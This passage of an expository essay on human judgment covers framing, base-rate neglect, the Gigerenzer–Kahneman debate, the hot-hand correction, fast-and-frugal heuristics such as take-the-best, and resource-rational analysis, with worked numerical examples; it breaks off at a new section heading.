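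Prospect theory, their descriptive theory of choice, explains this without any of the three heuristics. In this theory, each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, while 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths.

The wording may not be as equivalent as it looks. David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that the effect vanished when he specified exact numbers. A less famous problem from the 1981 article is harder to explain away. Participants made two choices together:

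- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

When Tversky and Kahneman gave people two choices, most took the sure gain in one and the gamble in the other, and 73% chose both. Combined, those options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options most people rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When 86 other people saw the combined options, all of them chose the better one. No interpretation of the wording can justify preferring to have $10 less.

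### Fast intuition and slow deliberation

Many psychologists explain such results with a dual-process theory, which distinguishes intuition from deliberation. Intuition is fast, automatic and effortless, and works largely by association, while deliberation is slow and effortful but can follow a rule. Kahneman, who drew on this distinction in his 2002 Nobel lecture, describes people's deliberate monitoring of their intuitions as rather lax. One of his examples is a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, with the bat costing $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, and about half of a group of Princeton students gave that answer. A quick check shows that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

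On this account, Linda's resemblance to a feminist comes to mind at once, and people base their answer on it unless something prompts them to check. That fits the finding that training in statistics helped much more when the comparison was obvious. When Tversky and Kahneman placed the two statements about Linda in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science still broke the rule.

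However, deliberation does not guarantee a right answer. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments, a correct one based on the conjunction rule and another based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, and 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

### What a positive test means

Base-rate neglect matters most in medicine. Suppose 1% of women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Bayes's rule gives the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer:

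P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

In 1982 the physician David Eddy reported that about 95 of 100 doctors, given nearly identical figures, put the chance of cancer after a positive result at between 70% and 80%. They had apparently confused this with the chance of a positive result in someone who has cancer.

The same information is much easier to use as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in a single population. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the roughly 103 women who test positive have cancer. Gigerenzer attributes the advantage to this format requiring fewer steps. The counts 8 and 95 already reflect how rare the disease is, so the reader only has to add them and compare 8 with the total. Percentages such as 80% and 9.6% refer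 to groups of very different sizes, so the reader has to weight them by the base rate.

*How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) reviews experiments with a similar problem, in which one person in 1,000 has a disease and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 2%. Of 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School, 18% gave that answer and almost half said 95%. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that 12% of Stanford students answered correctly with the original wording and 76% with frequencies. When students first marked the sick and the positive cases on a grid of 100 squares, 92% were right. These results are unusually good. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the studies on this question in 2017 and found that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%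 on average, a large improvement that still leaves most people with a wrong answer.

### Gigerenzer's objections

Gigerenzer goes further and argues that many of the supposed errors in such experiments break no valid norm. Part of his case is about language. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he points out that the Oxford English Dictionary's meanings of "probable" include "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth". It is sensible to find a story about a feminist bank teller more plausible than one that leaves out what the description led readers to expect. He also cites studies in which 20 to 50% of participants took "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. As with framing, he regards such inferences as intelligent rather than fallacious.

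This probably explains some of the wrong answers, but not all. Tversky and Kahneman had also asked a question that contained neither "probable" nor "and". They offered people $25 if a chosen sequence of colours appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can only appear if the shorter one does, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of those playing for real money chose it.

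Gigerenzer also objects to applying probability theory to single events. Frequentists, who interpret probability as how often something happens in a long series, hold that the theory does not apply to whether one particular woman is a bank teller. If they are right, the students broke no rule of probability. Gigerenzer supports the distinction between single events and frequencies with an experiment on overconfidence. People answered general-knowledge questions with an average confidence of 67% and got 52% right. But when he and his colleagues asked them how many of each 50 questions they had answered correctly, their estimates also averaged 52%.

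The frequentist view is a weak defence of the Linda answers, because the Dutch book argument applies to bets on single events and a woman with a positive test wants to know about her own case. Gigerenzer's position may be more moderate than it sounds. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* concludes that he does not deny that norms exist for single cases, and objects only that psychologists took them for granted. Gigerenzer (2001) says that finding a norm requires analysing the situation, including which group of cases people have in mind.

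That advice is most useful for base rates. Bayes's rule requires the base rate of the group from which the case comes. The 1% in the screening example applies to women who attend routine screening, but cancer is more common among women who see a doctor because they have found a lump. In the engineer and lawyer experiment, the psychologists had made up the sketches, and participants had only the word "random" as evidence that the sketches had been drawn from the group. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues let participants draw the sketches from an urn, their estimates were closer to those Bayes's rule gives than to those expected if they had ignored the base rate entirely.

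His last complaint is that psychologists can use heuristics to explain opposite results, so the heuristics predict neither. If people neglect base rates, a psychologist can cite representativeness, and if they rely on base rates too much, the psychologist can say that they anchored on them.

### The exchange of 1996

Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), and he replied in the same issue of *Psychological Review*. They accused him of claiming that asking for frequencies makes all such errors disappear, and pointed to errors that remain. In one of their experiments, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", and gave a median of 13.4. Others estimated how many seven-letter words have "n" as the sixth letter, and gave a median of 4.7, although these include every seven-letter word ending in "ing".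 Kahneman and Tversky also noted that they had discovered the benefit of frequencies themselves. In 1983, 65% of students had estimated that the percentage of men who are over 55 and have had a heart attack is higher than the percentage who have had a heart attack. When the question asked for numbers out of 100 men, only 25% made this mistake.

Kahneman and Tversky defended the norm by observing that most people readily apply the conjunction rule to a single event when asked whether someone is more likely to die within a week or within a year. They added that few members of the public share frequentists' reluctance to assign probabilities to single events. Gigerenzer replied that following a rule in one case does not oblige anyone to follow it in all cases. He denied having made the sweeping claim about frequencies and said that his models predict when frequencies help and when they do not.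 He also argued that the conjunction fallacy was not supposed to show inconsistency between answers given at different times or by different people.

The two sides agreed on more of the evidence than their tone suggests, including that asking for counts reduces errors. Kahneman and Tversky have the stronger argument about the norm, since anyone who breaks the rule in the die problem does worse. Gigerenzer is more convincing about explanation, because his opponents said that frequencies make the right answer "transparent" without explaining why.

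Later experiments support parts of both positions. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (2010), Charness, Karni and Levin found significantly fewer errors on the Linda problem than the original study when they offered mild incentives, and far fewer when people could consult others, especially in groups of three. In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The fallacy appeared with only some frequency wordings, and the two still disagreed about why. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known experiments with more than 6,000 people, confirmed anchoring and the framing effect in the disease problem, though the framing effect was only about half its original size.

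### The hot hand

In the case of the "hot hand", the researchers made the error. Basketball fans believe that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky tested this in 1985. In one part of the study, 26 college players took about 100 shots each, and the researchers compared each player's success rate after runs of hits and after runs of misses. They found little difference and concluded that the hot hand is an illusion. In their view, people expect even short random sequences to look mixed, so they mistake ordinary runs for streaks. The hot hand was a standard example of a cognitive bias for three decades.

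In 2018 the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the comparison was biased. To see why, we can take each possible sequence of three fair coin flips and calculate the share of heads among the flips that immediately follow a head.

| Sequence | Flips after a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
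| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| TTT | 0 | – | – |

The six sequences that have a share are equally likely, so the expected share is (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%. Most people would expect 50%. The flips are independent, and 4 of the 8 flips after a head in the table are heads. The average falls below one half because it gives every sequence the same weight, however many flips follow a head. HHH has two such flips, both heads, but counts no more than HTT, which has only one, a tail.

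The same thing happens with basketball players. Someone who makes half of 100 shots at random should, on average, appear to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. A player who shoots equally well after both is therefore doing better after hits than would be expected by chance. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this and found an average hot hand of more than 10 percentage points in the 1985 data.

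Fans were right that the hot hand exists, although this result does not prove that they judge its size correctly, and they may well see streaks where there are none. The psychologists who corrected them misjudged what probability theory implies for a short series of shots, and so measured them against the wrong number. Calling an answer biased is justified only if the norm is sound and the expected answer follows from it. If a test of machine reasoning based its answer key on the 1985 article, a model would lose marks for correctly saying that players can get hot.

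## Ecological rationality: when a simple rule beats a full calculation

Alongside his objections to the heuristics and biases programme, Gigerenzer offers a different standard, which he calls ecological rationality. By this standard, a way of deciding is rational if it succeeds in the environment where people use it, so the same heuristic can be rational in one environment and not in another. *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) contrasts this standard with coherence norms, which apply the same way in every situation. A test of coherence needs only a person's answers, but a test of ecological rationality also needs the correct answers, a realistic sample of the problems people face and usually a rival method.

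To calculate where a high ball will land, a baseball player would need to know its speed, angle and spin, as well as the wind. Players instead fix their eyes on the ball and adjust their running speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, which brings them to the right spot. Baron defended heuristics on the ground that the time they save may justify a worse answer. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), use the baseball example to introduce a stronger claim, that a heuristic can give a more accurate answer than a fuller calculation even when there is no need to limit information or computing time.

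### Take-the-best

Their main example is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) introduced in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*. It is a heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It relies on cues, which are facts that point towards an answer, and has four steps:

1. Order the cues by validity, the share of correct answers a cue gives when it favours one city. Suppose a person knows of 40 pairs of cities in which only one city has a top-league football team, and that city is the larger one in 34 of them. The validity of this cue is 34/40, or 0.85.
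2. Look up both cities on the most valid cue, then on the next.
3. Stop at the first cue that discriminates, meaning that one city has the feature and the other does not.
4. Choose the city that has it. If no cue discriminates, guess.

Here are two invented cities:

| Cue | Validity | Arnau | Belmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 0.90 | no | no |
| Top-league football team | 0.85 | yes | no |
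| University | 0.75 | no | yes |
| Major airport | 0.70 | no | yes |

The first cue does not distinguish Arnau from Belmar. The second favors Arnau, so take-the-best selects Arnau without using the university or airport cues. Tallying, a different heuristic, counts the cues favoring each option and selects Belmar by two to one.

Which answer is better depends on how much the cues overlap. If the cues were independent, Bayes's rule would multiply their odds. The football team gives odds of 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, in favour of Arnau. The university and the airport together give 3 × 2.33, or 7, in favour of Belmar, so Belmar would be slightly more likely to be the larger city. But if every city with a university also had an airport and no other city did, the airport would add nothing, and the odds would favour Arnau by 5.67 to 3. Multiple regression, a statistical method, estimates a weight for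 each cue that allows for its overlap with the others. With only a few known cities, those estimates may be poor.

### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

In the technical sense used here, bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction a method would make over many possible samples of data. It is different from cognitive bias. Variance is how much the predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true pattern.

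Suppose July days in some town average 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 6 degrees, so the noise is 36. A visitor who doesn't know the average wants to predict the temperature on another July day. The visitor could average the temperatures from a random sample of July days, or predict 18 degrees every time.

| Prediction | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 4 known days | 0 | 9 | 36 | 45 |
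| Average of 16 known days | 0 | 2.25 | 36 | 38.25 |
| Always 18 degrees | 4 | 0 | 36 | 40 |

The fixed guess is wrong on average, but it beats the four-day average because an unusually hot or cold sample doesn't change it. With 16 days, the sample average is better. A fixed guess of 5 degrees would do worse than either sample average, so a simple rule helps only if it is roughly right.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with real temperatures, fitting curves to samples of 30 days from London in 2000. More flexible curves matched the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the temperatures on the other days. The more flexible curves had partly fitted random variation in the sample, a mistake known as overfitting.

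Take-the-best avoids one source of variance because it does not estimate how the cues overlap. To isolate this effect, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that recalculates each cue's validity after taking the earlier cues into account. The simple version predicted better in one artificial environment and worse in another. Variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both.

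### Tests on real data

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 real prediction problems, including house prices, professors' salaries, homelessness and school drop-out rates. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes the design. The datasets contained 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The researchers trained each method on a random half of the objects, then tested it on pairs from the other half.

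Multiple regression fit the known half best, but take-the-best was on average more accurate on the new half than both regression and tallying. It looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences of decision theorists to predict the result, experienced theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

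The homelessness problem shows how crude the rule can be. Its best cue was whether a city had rent control, with a validity of 0.90. That cue correctly ranks Los Angeles above Chicago, but it wrongly ranks New York above Chicago, which had more homeless people per million inhabitants.

Take-the-best has also been tested against methods that are harder to beat than regression. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues used data on the populations of German cities to compare it with a neural network, decision trees and methods that classify a new case by its resemblance to known ones. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but lost when they learned from more. Henry Brighton later pointed out that the test had included the cities used for learning, which favours methods that overfit. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best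 was ahead at every sample size.

Take-the-best did not always win. Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey ran a Bayesian network on the same 20 problems. It took days of computing and was on average up to three percentage points more accurate than take-the-best. More data can also reverse the result. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalysed the house prices and found that take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases but lost with 100.

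### One number against Google Flu Trends

The best-known comparison of a simple rule with big data concerns influenza. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits related to flu. Its engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007. In 2009 it failed to predict the swine flu, which spread in summer, when the training data showed little flu. The engineers then expanded the model to about 160 variables, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015 after two more updates.

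In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses a single number. The rule predicts that the share of doctor visits that are flu-related this week will equal the most recent share reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They based it on the human tendency to rely on recent experience. In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, Gigerenzer adds that people do so mainly when the more distant past is a poor guide. Across all weeks from March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

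That comparison favored the rule, because it used final figures that the agency had revised after first publishing them. For weeks with surviving initial reports, the rule's average error was 0.27 points, still well below Google's 0.42. A regression on the same single number did slightly better than the rule, at 0.24. This suggests that the rule did well mainly because last week's official figure is a very good predictor, while Google's model used search queries instead. The result is a good reason to check a complex model against a simple one, but a weaker reason to prefer heuristics to calculation.

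In a reply to commentaries on the article, Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried a hybrid, which takes last week's figure and adds 0.44 times the change from the week before. They estimated the 0.44 from earlier data. The hybrid reduced the average error only slightly.

### When simple rules do well

Three conditions favour such rules. The first is a dominant cue. Suppose the correct weights of four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so the later cues can never outweigh an earlier one, and take-the-best gives the same answer as adding up the weighted cues. Only 4 of the 20 problems had weights like this, but the two methods can also agree on a particular pair of cities under the other two conditions. The second is that one city is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on one. The third is that one city's running count of favourable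 cues, taken from the most important down, never falls behind the other's. Wang and colleagues report an analysis by Özgür Şimşek of 51 real datasets. In half of them, at least 90% of comparisons met one of these conditions.

A dominant-cue structure explains why take-the-best often loses no accuracy by stopping early, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will outperform other methods. Take-the-best did worse than its more elaborate version in an artificial environment that had this structure.

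The second condition is scarce data. Across the 20 problems, take-the-best had a larger advantage over regression when there were fewer objects per cue. With more data, regression estimates its weights more precisely, so its variance falls.

The third condition is an unstable world, where the future may differ from the past in unforeseen ways. Commenting on the flu article, the econometrician Jennifer Castle considers a series whose average shifts without the forecaster noticing. In the next period, a forecast that repeats the latest value is unbiased, while the model that was best before the shift is biased. She also cites cases in which complex models adapted better than simple ones. Katsikopoulos and colleagues mention an older comparison in which economists beat simple rules at forecasting stable quantities such as government spending, but did worse on volatile ones such as interest rates.

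### Building heuristics into algorithms

In *Psychological AI* (2024), Gigerenzer proposes designing algorithms from what psychologists know about human heuristics. He limits the proposal to ill-defined situations that can change unexpectedly, which excludes stable problems such as chess and Go. His two examples are the flu rule and the prediction of reoffending, where he uses the finding that people remember less precise numbers better. Wang and colleagues cite a three-feature rule that was as accurate as COMPAS, an algorithm US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. A judge can check the simple rule for discrimination, but cannot see how COMPAS reaches its predictions.

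In a 2021 talk also called *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer shows a rule for spotting vulnerable banks from a project with the Bank of England. The rule checks three conditions in order and raises a red flag as soon as one is met: the bank's leverage ratio (its capital relative to its assets) is below 4.1%, a second capital ratio is below 16.8%, or its loans exceed 1.4 times its deposits. In predicting which banks failed in 2008, this rule was competitive with logistic regression, a standard tool for estimating the probability of such events.

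Fewer studies have tested simple rules against more modern methods. One rule treats a customer who has bought nothing for nine months as lost. It made fewer errors than a standard statistical model when applied to customers of an airline (23% against 27%) and a clothing company (17% against 25%), and did equally well for an online CD shop. In 2018 Florian Artinger and colleagues tested rules of this kind on 60 datasets about repeat purchases, hospital admissions and terrorist attacks. On average, the rules predicted better than random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

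These contests did not include large language models, and it is unclear how far their results apply to them. Very large neural networks often predict well even though they have enough adjustable parameters to memorize their training data, contrary to what the simple version of the bias-variance argument implies. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, reconsider the preference for simpler models. A language model also brings a great deal of knowledge to a new question, so scarce data about the particular case may matter less. An unstable world remains a difficulty, because the world can change after the model's training text ends.

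### Choosing the right rule

If every heuristic works only in some environments, a reasoner must know which one to use. Gigerenzer and the psychologist Peter Todd have proposed guidelines, such as using take-the-best when cues overlap strongly and differ widely in validity. In *Cognitive success* (2014), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz objects that a person often can't tell in advance whether such a condition holds. He and Paul Thorn also constructed environments in which following this guideline means using take-the-best where it does poorly and avoiding it where it does well.

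Schurz sees a dilemma for the view that rationality is local. If a complete list gave the best method for each environment, following the list would be the best method everywhere, and rationality would no longer be local. Results in learning theory show that no method of prediction can be best in every environment, so there is no such list. Yet people move between environments with some success, which would be hard to explain if they had no fairly general way of choosing a method.

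People may learn from feedback which strategy to use. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked participants to play bank consultants and judge which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six cues. Participants judged 24 pairs without feedback, then began to find out whether they were right. Take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90% of the time for one group, and a weighted sum did so for another. Choices that agreed with take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second.

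In Schurz's more general version, a reasoner records how well each available method has predicted and gives more weight to those with better records. He reports a proof that, in any environment, one such scheme does at least as well in the long run as the best method available to it, although it can do slightly worse in the short run. The scheme combines a general rule for choosing methods with local rules for predicting. But a reasoner needs feedback to build a record, and heuristics have their clearest advantage when feedback is scarce. Wang and colleagues suggest that people mostly learn from others which rule to use, but acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how.

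### Success is also a norm

Schurz argues, contrary to what some psychologists have hoped, that judging reasoning by its results still requires norms, because nobody can call a method successful without saying what it is meant to achieve, and choosing that goal is normative. In practice, Todd and Gigerenzer count correct predictions and subtract for the effort of searching and computing. Someone who cares more about avoiding one disastrous error than about the number of correct answers could reasonably use a different standard.

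Schurz defends accuracy as a goal because it serves almost every other goal. To choose between actions, a person has to predict what each would lead to, whatever they want to achieve. He allows for exceptions, such as a patient who feels better because of an exaggerated belief in a pill.

He also agrees with Gigerenzer that coherence is not enough, but probability theory is still needed. An ecological test measures whether a heuristic succeeds, and researchers use averages and random samples to show that it does. The bias-variance formula, which helps explain why it succeeds, is itself a theorem of probability theory.

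### Heuristics as Bayesian inference

Parpart and colleagues challenge the claim that ignoring information is what makes heuristics accurate. They work with Bayesian models, which combine the data with a prior, meaning what the reasoner assumes before seeing the data. Their first model is a variant of ridge regression, which chooses the weights of the cues by making this sum as small as possible:

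squared errors on known cases + θ × sum of squared weights

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ means a stronger prior belief that the weights are small. In their variant, the reasoner also knows in advance which way each cue points. As the prior becomes stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero, but they also become more nearly equal. Only their relative sizes affect which option gets the higher total, so with an infinitely strong prior the model just counts cues, which is tallying.

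A second model has a prior against using the overlap between cues. It gives the same answers as take-the-best when the prior is infinitely strong and the decision rule follows the single strongest signal. The prior explains why take-the-best ignores overlap, but the heuristic's reliance on one cue comes from the decision rule Parpart and colleagues added.

When they ran both models on the 20 datasets from 1999, a prior of intermediate strength gave the best predictions on every one. Using all the data cautiously beat both ignoring some of it and trusting it completely. The same is true in the temperature example. If the visitor predicts a value halfway between 18 degrees and the average of the known days, the expected error is 39.25 with four days and about 37.6 with 16, lower than for either method alone.

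On this account, heuristics do well because they rely on an assumption that is roughly true of the environment, but a less extreme form of that assumption does even better. That weakens the case for building take-the-best into software when accuracy is the only aim, because engineers can use a method such as ridge regression instead. They still have to decide how strong the prior should be, and they can test this on held-out data, but the test is less reliable when data are scarce.

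An earlier attempt treated take-the-best as a special case of a general model. Wang and colleagues argue that this is progress only if the general model is specific enough to make its own predictions. Parpart and colleagues' models meet that requirement, since they predicted the 20 datasets better than the heuristics did. It is still unclear whether people use heuristics or something closer to an intermediate model, which may require more computation than a brain can manage.

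### Learning from realistic tasks

Testing whether people's assumptions fit their environment requires a description of that environment. To explain why people can pick good stocks by recognizing a company's name, Gigerenzer once had to count how often newspapers mentioned company names. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues used a language model to describe environments on a larger scale. They asked Anthropic's Claude 2 to invent thousands of everyday prediction problems, such as estimating weight from calorie intake, and to supply plausible numbers for each. They then trained a separate neural network on these problems until it could learn a new one from a few examples. Such training brings a network close to ideal Bayesian learning on the kinds of problems it has seen.

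The resulting models reproduced many human patterns across 15 experiments on learning and choice. About 75% of the generated relationships between two quantities were straight lines, and most of these sloped upwards. The network learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, as people do.

Jagadish and colleagues generated three sets of problems involving choices between two options and trained a model on each set. When the cues' order of importance was known, the model relied mostly on one cue. When only the direction of each cue was known, it weighted the cues about equally. When neither was known, it used a weighted combination. People had used the same three strategies in an earlier experiment with these conditions. One general learning method thus produced something like take-the-best, tallying or regression, depending on the training problems, without anyone programming a heuristic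 or a rule for choosing one.

In two experiments without such hints, the model best explained the choices of an estimated 73% and 63% of participants, compared with models that always used one cue or weighted all cues equally. Its lead was much smaller in one category-learning experiment, where it best explained 43% of participants and an older Bayesian model best explained 41%. Jagadish and colleagues also used language models to predict people's choices directly, but these did worse than the networks trained on the generated problems.

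The study depends on the generated problems being realistic. Jagadish and colleagues found that some of the problems' statistics were similar to those of real datasets. But Claude 2 learned about the world from what people write, so its problems may partly reflect how people imagine quantities are related. If people overestimate how often one thing rises with another, a model trained on such problems could reproduce the mistake and still predict people's behaviour well.

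## Resource rationality, and whether machines share human limits

In Gigerenzer's most striking cases, a simple rule predicts better than a full calculation. Baron's defence of heuristics applies even when they predict worse, because a full calculation may take more time and effort than the extra accuracy is worth. Resource rationality turns this defence into a standard, by which a reasoner should use the strategy with the best results after accounting for the time and computation it takes. Even if human heuristics meet this standard, a language model may not have the same reason to use them, because its limits on time and computation are different.

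### From bounded rationality to a formula

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that human rationality is bounded, and that a sensible way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind using it. His best-known example is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Someone who wants to win at least $5 from one of seven gambles may find that the second always pays at least $5.50 and take it without looking at the remaining five. Gigerenzer developed Simon's point about the environment, and some AI researchers developed his point about the mind's limits.

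In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined rationality as running the best program a given machine can run, rather than choosing the best action, as in expected utility theory. They called a program bounded-optimal if no other program the machine could run would do better on average in its environment. For example, a chess program that finds the perfect move after its time has run out loses the game, so one that finds a good move in time is better for that machine. A machine can always meet this standard in principle, because it only has to run the best program available to it, but finding that program may be very hard.

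Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. In slightly simplified form, their formula is:

best heuristic = the h in H that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

H is the set of strategies that a brain can carry out, u is the value of the resulting judgment or decision, and E is the expected value. The cost is what the person could have done with the same time and mental effort. Solving this formula before every decision would take too much thought. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have mostly solved it in advance, so people can use the heuristic.

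They also suggest redefining cognitive bias as a violation of this standard rather than of logic, probability theory or expected utility theory. Many familiar biases, perhaps including anchoring, would then no longer count as biases.

### Anchoring as adjustment that stops

Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment is usually read as showing that people adjust too little from a starting number, in this case 10 or 65. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) ask how much adjustment would be worth the time it takes.

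In their model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate. As *Pause before action* explains, the person is more likely to accept the change when the new value is more probable and the current one is less probable. After enough steps, the starting number no longer affects the estimate. Early on, the estimate is still close to the starting number, and each further step takes time.

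As a simplified example, suppose a person's knowledge supports an estimate of 35%, and each adjustment halves the remaining gap. Each percentage point of error carries a penalty of 1 unit, and each adjustment carries a penalty of 5. Someone who starts at 10% has a gap of 25 points. The first adjustment reduces the error penalty by 12.5 units and the second by 6.25, but a third would reduce it by only about 3.1, so it is best to stop at 28.75%. For someone who starts at 65%, the first two adjustments reduce the error penalty by 15 and 7.5 units, and it is best to stop at 42.5%. Their answers differ by almost 14 points, even though both people have the same knowledge and stop at the best point. If the penalty for each adjustment were only 3 units, a third would be worthwhile for both, and the difference would shrink to about 7 points.

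The model therefore predicts that people will adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher, and more when the penalty for errors is higher. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, whether people had produced the starting number themselves or received it from the experimenter. The result for errors is hard to reconcile with the wheel experiment, in which paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The model also explains only why people stop adjusting early, not why they would start from a number that a wheel had just produced at random.

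### How many samples are enough

Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the ideal Bayesian prediction, but individual answers varied as if each person had thought of only a few baking times. In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues ask whether it can be rational to decide after considering so few possibilities.

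One of their examples is a driver who must choose between a bridge and a tunnel. The driver cannot average over every possible state of the traffic, but can imagine one, with likelier states coming to mind more often. Each imagined state is a mental sample. Suppose the bridge is faster with probability 0.7. A single sample then favours the bridge 70% of the time and the tunnel 30% of the time, and a driver who follows it is right with probability

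0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

With three samples, the majority favours the bridge with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. The driver is then right with probability 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 0.61. With unlimited samples the driver always takes the bridge and is right 70% of the time.

Now suppose someone makes many such choices in a row. Each right answer earns $1, a wrong one earns nothing, and acting on each choice takes 10 seconds.

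| Samples per choice | Right answers | Earnings per hour if a sample takes 1 second | Earnings per hour if a sample takes 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 50% | $180 | $180 |
| 1 | 58% | $190 | $207 |
| 3 | 61% | $170 | $214 |
| 7 | 65% | $138 | $219 |
| 25 | 69% | $71 | $200 |

When samples are slow, taking just one is best, although it gives the wrong answer 42% of the time. When they are ten times faster, taking seven is best. If they took no time, the person should take as many as possible and would earn $252.

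Vul and colleagues averaged over all probabilities instead of assuming 0.7. If a mistake loses as much as a right answer earns, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. They also reanalysed 25 experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. The more money was at stake, the more samples people seemed to use (a correlation of 0.61). But the researchers inferred the number of samples from the choices, so people may have done better for another reason, such as paying closer attention.

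### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

In the anchoring calculation, a cost of 5 units gave answers fairly close to the medians of 25% and 45% in the wheel experiment. A theorist free to choose this cost could fit many other results just as well. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs make this objection in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They point out that the theory relies on limited time in one domain, limited memory in another and limited attention in a third, and warn that this invites "just-so" stories. They would allow only one kind of limit, on how much information a mental representation can carry.

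Lieder and Griffiths reply that people have different kinds of limits, such as limited time and limited memory. But they accept that researchers must measure these limits independently, for instance with tests of processing speed, before treating the resulting heuristic as a norm. Where no measurement exists, a model should have to predict results that were not used to build it. They concede that mental limits are still difficult to measure, which makes their models hard to refute in practice.

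The theory has nonetheless made predictions that could have failed. In a gambling task where participants had to click to reveal each payoff, a computer search for the best strategy found a heuristic that nobody had described before. The heuristic is to check only what each bet pays if the most probable outcome occurs, and take the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment found that people use it in the kind of problem where it is the best strategy. In other tasks, people fell short of the optimum. They gather more evidence than is optimal in simple perceptual decisions, and in one planning task they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between quality and time. A theory that could fit any behavior as optimal would not have produced these results. However, many explanations of particular biases still assume demands on time and mental effort that nobody has measured, and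 these results don't justify those explanations.

### Which limits machines share

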